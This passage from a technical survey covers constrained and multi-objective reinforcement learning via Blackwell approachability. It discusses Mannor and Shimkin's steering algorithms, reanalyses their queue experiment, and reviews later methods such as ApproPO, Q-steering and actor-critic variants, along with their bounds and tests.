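As with ordinary MDRL, the guarantee does not cover every adversary. Mannor and Shimkin's Q-learning algorithm for average-reward games has the three properties if the adversary uses each action either a lasting share of the time or only finitely often. An adversary that keeps switching between long calm and long windy periods can violate this condition. Learners that build a model have these properties if the adversary keeps using all its actions.

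### Why the agent must be able to mix actions

Mannor and Shimkin wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first reinforcement learning algorithm to solve constrained stochastic games. Earlier work had addressed constrained MDPs, which have no adversary. In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) used the example of a donkey between two plates of food. While the donkey eats from one plate, someone may steal the other. It wants to lose as few plates as possible while eating enough to survive. Gábor and colleagues rank policies by how much the donkey eats, counting food only up to the amount it needs, and break ties in favour of fewer stolen plates.

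Gábor and colleagues use discounted rewards, which give less weight to later steps, and search only deterministic stationary policies. In the two-action example, such a policy must always play A or always play B, so it can earn at most 2 within the limit, a third less than the optimum. They also acknowledge that their truncation relies on an approximation that may lose the optimal solution.

The loss from excluding mixtures is often much smaller. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with K limits on average costs, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most K states, provided that every deterministic policy leads to a single recurring group of states. So with one limit and hundreds of states, a deterministic policy may differ from an optimal one in a single state. In *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*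 (2006), Geibel compared methods on 20 randomly generated problems with discounted rewards. A search over fixed weighted sums, which finds only deterministic policies, did about as well as linear programming, which can find randomised ones. The linear programs rarely produced randomised policies, but Geibel noted that one can construct problems where the difference matters.

The steering method can produce a mixture without randomising. In the two-action example with a floor of 3, an agent that starts with A has an average reward of 4 and an average cost of 1. It then steers toward lower cost by playing B, which brings the averages to 3 and 0.5. Without an adversary, every policy that MDRL learns for a direction can be deterministic, and the mixture comes from switching between them. Learning is also easier, because standard Q-learning with continued exploration is enough when no opponent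 can hold back actions.

### The queue experiment

Mannor and Shimkin tested the modified MDRL on a queue that holds up to nine messages. A new message arrives with probability 0.5 at each step, and the agent chooses a service probability of either 0.5 or 0.8. The reward is half the number of empty places, so maximising it keeps the queue short. The limit applies to the average service rate. There is no adversary, which makes this a constrained MDP. The agent used ten directions and an exploration probability of 0.01, and each run lasted ten million steps.

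For each of three limits, the paper reports the agent's final estimate of the best attainable reward but not the exact optimum. The queue is small enough to solve by hand, but the paper describes it in two inconsistent ways. According to the text, a message can leave only if the queue is not empty, but the printed transition formula also lets the agent serve a message as soon as it arrives at an empty queue. The last two columns below are new calculations of the optimum from the paper's parameters, one for each version.

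| Limit on average service rate | Agent's estimate | Optimum, following the text | Optimum, following the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.02 | 4.08 | 4.29 |
| 0.65 | 3.92 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| 0.55 | 3.45 | 3.23 | 3.47 |

(Simple threshold policies, which serve fast once the queue reaches a certain length, come within 0.02 of each optimum.)

The estimates rise as the limit loosens, as they should. Mannor and Shimkin report that the average reward vector typically moved to the corner of the estimated target and stayed close to it. The accuracy of the estimates depends on which version of the queue the simulation used. If it followed the text, the estimate for the tightest limit was about 0.2 too high, which a coarse list of directions could cause. If it followed the formula, that estimate was nearly right and the other two were almost 0.3 too low. Too few directions can only make the smallest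 cap too high, so estimates below the optimum would have to come from errors in the learned values.

In the experiment, the algorithm finds a plausible target and steers to it, but the problem is very easy. Ten states with two actions each make 20 state-action pairs, so ten million steps allow an average of 500,000 trials per pair. A linear program solves the same problem directly if the transition probabilities are known. The queue also has no adversary, so the experiment doesn't test the algorithm's main novelty, learning in constrained games.

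## What the guarantees leave out and what later algorithms changed

The 2004 paper's theorems guarantee that the average reward vector eventually reaches the target set or its ε-expansion, but they do not bound its distance from the target set after a given number of steps. They therefore can't be used to work out how many steps the agent should have needed in the queue experiment, where it took ten million to learn a problem with ten states. Mannor and Shimkin wrote that convergence speed and memory use could "undoubtedly be improved".

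### A rate for the whole method

Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, give such a bound for games that restart from the same state every H steps. The reward vectors within one of these episodes add up to a return vector, and the agent tries to bring the average return vector over K episodes to a closed convex target set. It does not know the transition probabilities, but it sees the adversary's actions. In each episode it does the following:

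1. Project the game onto the current steering direction, so that the reward is a single number.
2. Plan a policy for this projected game from transition frequencies recorded in all earlier episodes. Combinations of state and actions that the agent has rarely seen get a bonus, which encourages it to explore them. Then play the policy for one episode.
3. Update the average return vector and point the steering direction from it to the nearest point of the target set.

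This is close to CDRL with R-MAX as the learner and the estimated model kept from block to block, but the agent changes direction after every episode instead of waiting N(ε) steps for the learner to become good enough.

With high probability, the distance from an approachable target set after K episodes is at most of order

√(min(d, S) · d · H⁴ · S · A · B / K),

up to a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of objectives, S the number of states, and A and B the numbers of actions available to the agent and the adversary. Halving the distance thus takes about four times as many episodes. With two objectives, ten states, two actions for each player and ten steps per episode, the square root falls to 1 after 1.6 million episodes. That corresponds to an error of 0.1 per step, and the omitted factors would make the number of episodes considerably larger.

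Yu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, these are the first provably efficient algorithms for vector-valued Markov games (another name for stochastic games). MDRL and CDRL already had convergence guarantees for such games, so the new part is the explicit bound on the number of episodes. The preprint's reference list includes Shimkin's paper on online convex optimisation and a 2014 paper that Mannor co-wrote, but neither the 2001 nor the 2004 paper by Mannor and Shimkin.

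A weaker bound follows from CDRL, although Mannor and Shimkin did not state it. Blackwell's argument, applied to blocks instead of steps, shows that the distance from T^ε shrinks like 1/√n after n blocks. Getting within ε of T^ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² blocks, each of N(ε) steps. Even with the faster learners published since 2004, for which N(ε) is of order 1/ε², the total is of order 1/ε⁴ steps, while Yu and colleagues need on the order of 1/ε² episodes. For ε = 0.01, ignoring other factors, that is 100 million steps compared with 10,000 episodes.

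Their guarantee also covers targets that the agent cannot reach. If the temperature controller has a weaker heater that guarantees only 16 degrees, and the target is still 18 to 22, the separating condition fails by 2 degrees. Yu and colleagues call such a target δ-approachable, with δ = 2 in this example, and prove that the distance to the target is at most δ plus the same shrinking term. The agent does not need to know δ. The reasoning resembles that for MDRL's finite list of directions.

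The average may get closer than δ if the adversary is less hostile than it could be, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Yu and colleagues considered a stricter standard, the best response in hindsight to the adversary's actual play, but rejected it because it is computationally intractable even with scalar rewards.

When the opponents' policies are fixed, a modified algorithm also minimises a convex cost while approaching the target set. The set of achievable returns must do more than touch the target set at a tangent, because otherwise a small violation of the constraints could allow a large reduction in cost. Because the result assumes fixed opponents, it does not replace the modified MDRL for constrained games with an arbitrary adversary.

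### Updating one direction instead of storing many

CDRL avoids MDRL's exponential number of directions but has to learn again whenever the direction changes. Later researchers used online convex optimisation to choose directions more gradually. In online convex optimisation, a learner repeatedly chooses a point and then sees a convex loss function. It aims for low regret, meaning a total loss close to that of the best fixed point in hindsight.

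Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan showed in 2011 that low-regret algorithms can generate the steering directions in Blackwell's repeated games. They first treated target sets that are convex cones, then handled other convex sets by adding a dimension. Shimkin removed the detour through cones by writing the distance from the average reward vector m̄ to a closed convex set T as

the maximum, over vectors u of length at most 1, of (the smallest value of u·m over points m of T) − u·m̄.

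If m̄ is outside T, the maximum occurs at the steering direction. Replacing m̄ with a single reward vector m_t in the same expression gives that step's shortfall in direction u. The distance is therefore the largest average shortfall in any fixed direction.

Suppose the agent picks a direction u_t before each step and plays the optimal policy for that direction. If T is approachable, the expected shortfall in direction u_t is at most zero. A low-regret algorithm for choosing directions ensures that no fixed direction has a much larger average shortfall than the directions the agent chose, so after n steps with regret R, the distance is at most R/n.

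One suitable algorithm is online gradient descent. Let y_t be the point of T where u_t·m is smallest. The next direction is

u_{t+1} = u_t + η_t(y_t − m_t),

scaled back to length 1 if it is longer. The step size η_t shrinks like 1/√t, which makes the regret grow like √n and the distance shrink like 1/√n.

In the temperature example, u is a number between −1 and 1, and the agent heats when u is positive and cools when it is negative. Suppose u is 0.2 and, for simplicity, the step size is a constant 0.05. The agent heats and gets a reading of 30. The update uses the lower end of the target, 18, so u becomes 0.2 + 0.05 × (18 − 30) = −0.4. The agent then cools and gets 12. The update now uses the upper end, 22, so u becomes −0.4 + 0.05 × (22 − 12) = 0.1, and the agent heats again.

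Blackwell's rule is the special case of this scheme that uses "follow the leader", the algorithm that always picks the direction that would have been best so far. Shimkin uses this connection to show that the distance shrinks faster, at a rate of log n/n, when the target set has a smooth boundary.

Shimkin's results concern repeated games with known rewards and no changing state, so they do not cover learning a policy for each new direction. Yu and colleagues' second algorithm does this by combining the gradient update with their planning step, and it has the same bound as their first. The agent can use one model of the transitions to plan for any direction. It also no longer needs to find the closest point of the target set, only the point where a weighted sum is smallest, which is often easier to compute.

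With at least five states, going from two to five objectives multiplies the number of episodes in their bound by 6.25, apart from logarithmic factors. At M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the same change multiplies MDRL's bound on the number of directions by 64,000. The exponential growth therefore comes from covering all directions in advance, which an agent doesn't need to do to approach a target set. However, the planning algorithm suits only small problems, because it stores counts for every combination of state, actions and next state.

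### Mixtures of policies when there is no adversary

An MDP has no adversary, so a stationary policy is enough, and Mannor and Shimkin pointed out that other learning methods might therefore suit MDPs. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimisation). It uses changing directions during training but returns a fixed mixture of policies.

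In each round, ApproPO chooses a direction by online gradient descent and gives the resulting scalar reward to any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It estimates the learned policy's average discounted total reward vector and uses this to update the direction. After the last round, it returns an equally weighted mixture of the learned policies. The agent draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the end.

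After n rounds, the expected total under the mixture is as close to the target set as any mixture can get, apart from a term proportional to 1/√n and errors from the learning algorithm and the estimates. This rate is per round, and each round may involve a whole training run. The bound is also loose. With reward vectors of length at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total can reach length 100, and the 1/√n term, which scales with that length, falls to 1 only after 10,000 rounds.

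To save training time, ApproPO stores its earlier policies and reuses any that already do well enough in the new direction. The stored policies also help when the designer wants to maximise one reward under limits on others. ApproPO can search for the highest attainable reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible floors for that reward, whereas the modified MDRL estimates a cap from each direction.

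Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small grid world in which a Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The rover took a random action instead of the chosen one 5% of the time. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2, and the reward, which fell slightly with each step, had to be at least −0.17. They compared ApproPO with RCPO, a method by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor that maximises reward under limits on other quantities. Over 25 runs, ApproPO met the safety limit and reached a similar reward to RCPO after a similar number of samples, about 8,000. Because they had set the minimum reward slightly below RCPO's final result, the test shows that ApproPO can match RCPO but doesn't show whether it can find better policies.

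The other test shows the benefit of a target set more clearly. Miryoosefi and colleagues required the rover to spread its visits over part of the grid, keeping the distance between its visit frequencies and a uniform distribution to at most 0.12. This constraint couples the frequencies of all the cells, so RCPO, which accepts only separate limits on individual quantities, cannot impose it. ApproPO satisfied it. The direction had 66 components in this test, and MDRL's bound on the number of directions would exceed 10^100 at M = 1 and ε = 0.1.

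### Steering a single run or drawing a mixture

Drawing a policy from a mixture once per episode controls the average outcome over many episodes, but not the outcome of any one. In the earlier two-action example, an equal mixture of "always A" and "always B" meets the cost limit of 0.5 in expectation, but half of all episodes have an average cost of 1. In a process that never restarts, the agent would draw only once and might play A forever.

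Steering avoids this by switching between A and B within the same run. A stationary policy that chooses randomly between A and B at every step also works, because its long-run averages converge to the same values. In a process with several states, though, the right probabilities in each state depend on how often each policy visits that state, so averaging the policies' action probabilities is not enough to find them.

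A fixed policy is simpler to run if the environment stays the same, but steering can respond when the environment changes. In the temperature example with known weather, a heater share of 4/9 kept the average at 20 degrees. If the readings later fall from 30 and 12 to 26 and 10, the same share gives an average of only 17.1, below the target, so a steering agent would heat more often.

To steer its average reward toward the target set, Mannor and Shimkin's agent needs to keep measuring its rewards. Vamplew and Foale (2026) analyse this requirement in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, for agents whose best action depends on the rewards they have already received. In one of their examples, the first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and in the second step the agent chooses which of the two to add. If the aim is to maximise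 the smaller total, an agent that remembers its first reward can always finish with (4, 4). A policy that sees only the current state chooses wrongly half the time and leaves one objective at zero.

Such an agent still needs reward measurements after it has finished learning. This can be a problem for a robot trained with motion-capture equipment or thermal cameras that are not available where it works. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards. They do not discuss Mannor and Shimkin's method, but it also needs these measurements, because the agent computes its direction from the average reward vector. If the agent steered using predicted rewards, random errors would tend to average out, but a constant bias would not. For example, if the model always overestimated the temperature by one degree, the true average could settle one degree below the target.

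### Dropping the reference state

MDRL also needs to know a reference state. In *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) extended geometric steering with two algorithms, w-steering and Q-steering. Both aim for Pareto-optimal behaviour, in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. In their experiments, Q-steering did significantly better than w-steering when the agent had no information about which states recur. Vamplew and colleagues also let a person adjust the target point during learning, and applied Q-steering to a home battery charged by solar panels.

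Both algorithms substantially outperformed stationary deterministic policies, but these are a weak baseline because a stationary randomised policy can also beat them, as the two-action example shows. The results support Q-steering as a practical option when the recurrent states are unknown, but they do not prove that it converges against arbitrary adversaries.

A more basic difficulty is that a process with continuous states, such as exact room temperatures, may never return to the same state. *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2025) replaces the reference state with a set of states. The agent may change its policy only when the process is in this set and a minimum number of steps has passed since the last change. The paper also replaces MDRL's J learners with a single actor-critic, a learner that adjusts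 a policy (the actor) using estimates of its value (the critic). The direction changes more slowly than the policy so that the policy has time to adapt.

Misra and colleagues bound the long-run distance from the target set by the sum of four errors:

- the gap between the current policy and the best available one for the current direction;
- the amount by which even the best available policies fail the separating condition;
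- the lag between the direction in use and the true steering direction, multiplied by twice the maximum reward length;
- the effect of starting and ending a cycle at different points of the return set, which shrinks as the minimum cycle length grows.

The bound does not include a finite-time rate, and the errors from learning and lag vanish only if the policy and direction converge. The method also still requires recurrence, meaning that the process must keep coming back to the return set under every policy of both players. Misra and colleagues note that Milman removed this assumption in 2006, but computing the resulting policies requires constants that a learner does not have.

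They tested the algorithm on a simulated 50-square-metre room with a heat pump. The agent controlled heating, ventilation and humidity every 15 minutes, while an adversary changed the outdoor temperature and the number of occupants. The target set limited discomfort, humidity violations and energy cost. The table gives the average distance from the target set after 180 simulated days, over 12 runs.

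| Method | Learners | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues' algorithm | 1 | 0.064 |
| Fixed equal weights | 1 | 0.116 |
| MDRL | 15 | 0.209 |
| Constrained-MDP method with adaptive penalties | 1 | 0.316 |
| Rule-based thermostat | none | 3.208 |

The new algorithm came closest but narrowly missed the limits on discomfort and cost. MDRL did worse than fixed equal weights, probably because its learners had to divide the data. The 180 days contained 17,280 steps, an average of 1,152 per learner. The test did not include CDRL or the version of MDRL in which all learners update at every step. The result is good evidence against basic MDRL when data are scarce, but weaker evidence against Mannor and Shimkin's approach as a whole.

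### Other research in 2025 and 2026

Much of the other recent theory concerns repeated games without a changing state. Lee and colleagues relate approachability to gradient equilibrium, a condition in online learning under which the average gradient of the losses goes to zero. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) studies approachability when the agent can optimise only approximately. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) applies the theory to prediction intervals, which should contain the true outcome at a chosen long-run rate. These results may eventually lead to better ways to choose directions, but they do not show how to learn policies in an unknown stochastic game.

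*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) takes a different approach to games with several objectives. It looks for equilibria, in which each player responds well to the others, and proves that these are exactly the equilibria of the games obtained by giving the players fixed weights on their objectives. Existing algorithms for scalar rewards can therefore find them. This approach suits players with known objectives, whereas a target set suits an agent that needs a guarantee whatever the others do.

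*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists multi-objective alignment among the applications of approachability, but cautions that how closely these applications connect to current practice varies considerably. Training a language model on a weighted sum of rewards for, say, helpfulness and harmlessness is by itself only analogous to approachability. In approachability, the agent must set the weights based on the running average of the rewards and have a nearly optimal policy for each new set of weights.

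Even a training method that met both conditions would control only the average over the training run, but users receive the final model. In the two-action example, an agent that alternates between A and B meets the cost limit on average, but a copy saved while the agent is playing A would keep playing A and always exceed the limit. Developers would have to deploy a mixture of saved models, much as ApproPO uses a mixture of policies, or show separately that the final model meets the target.
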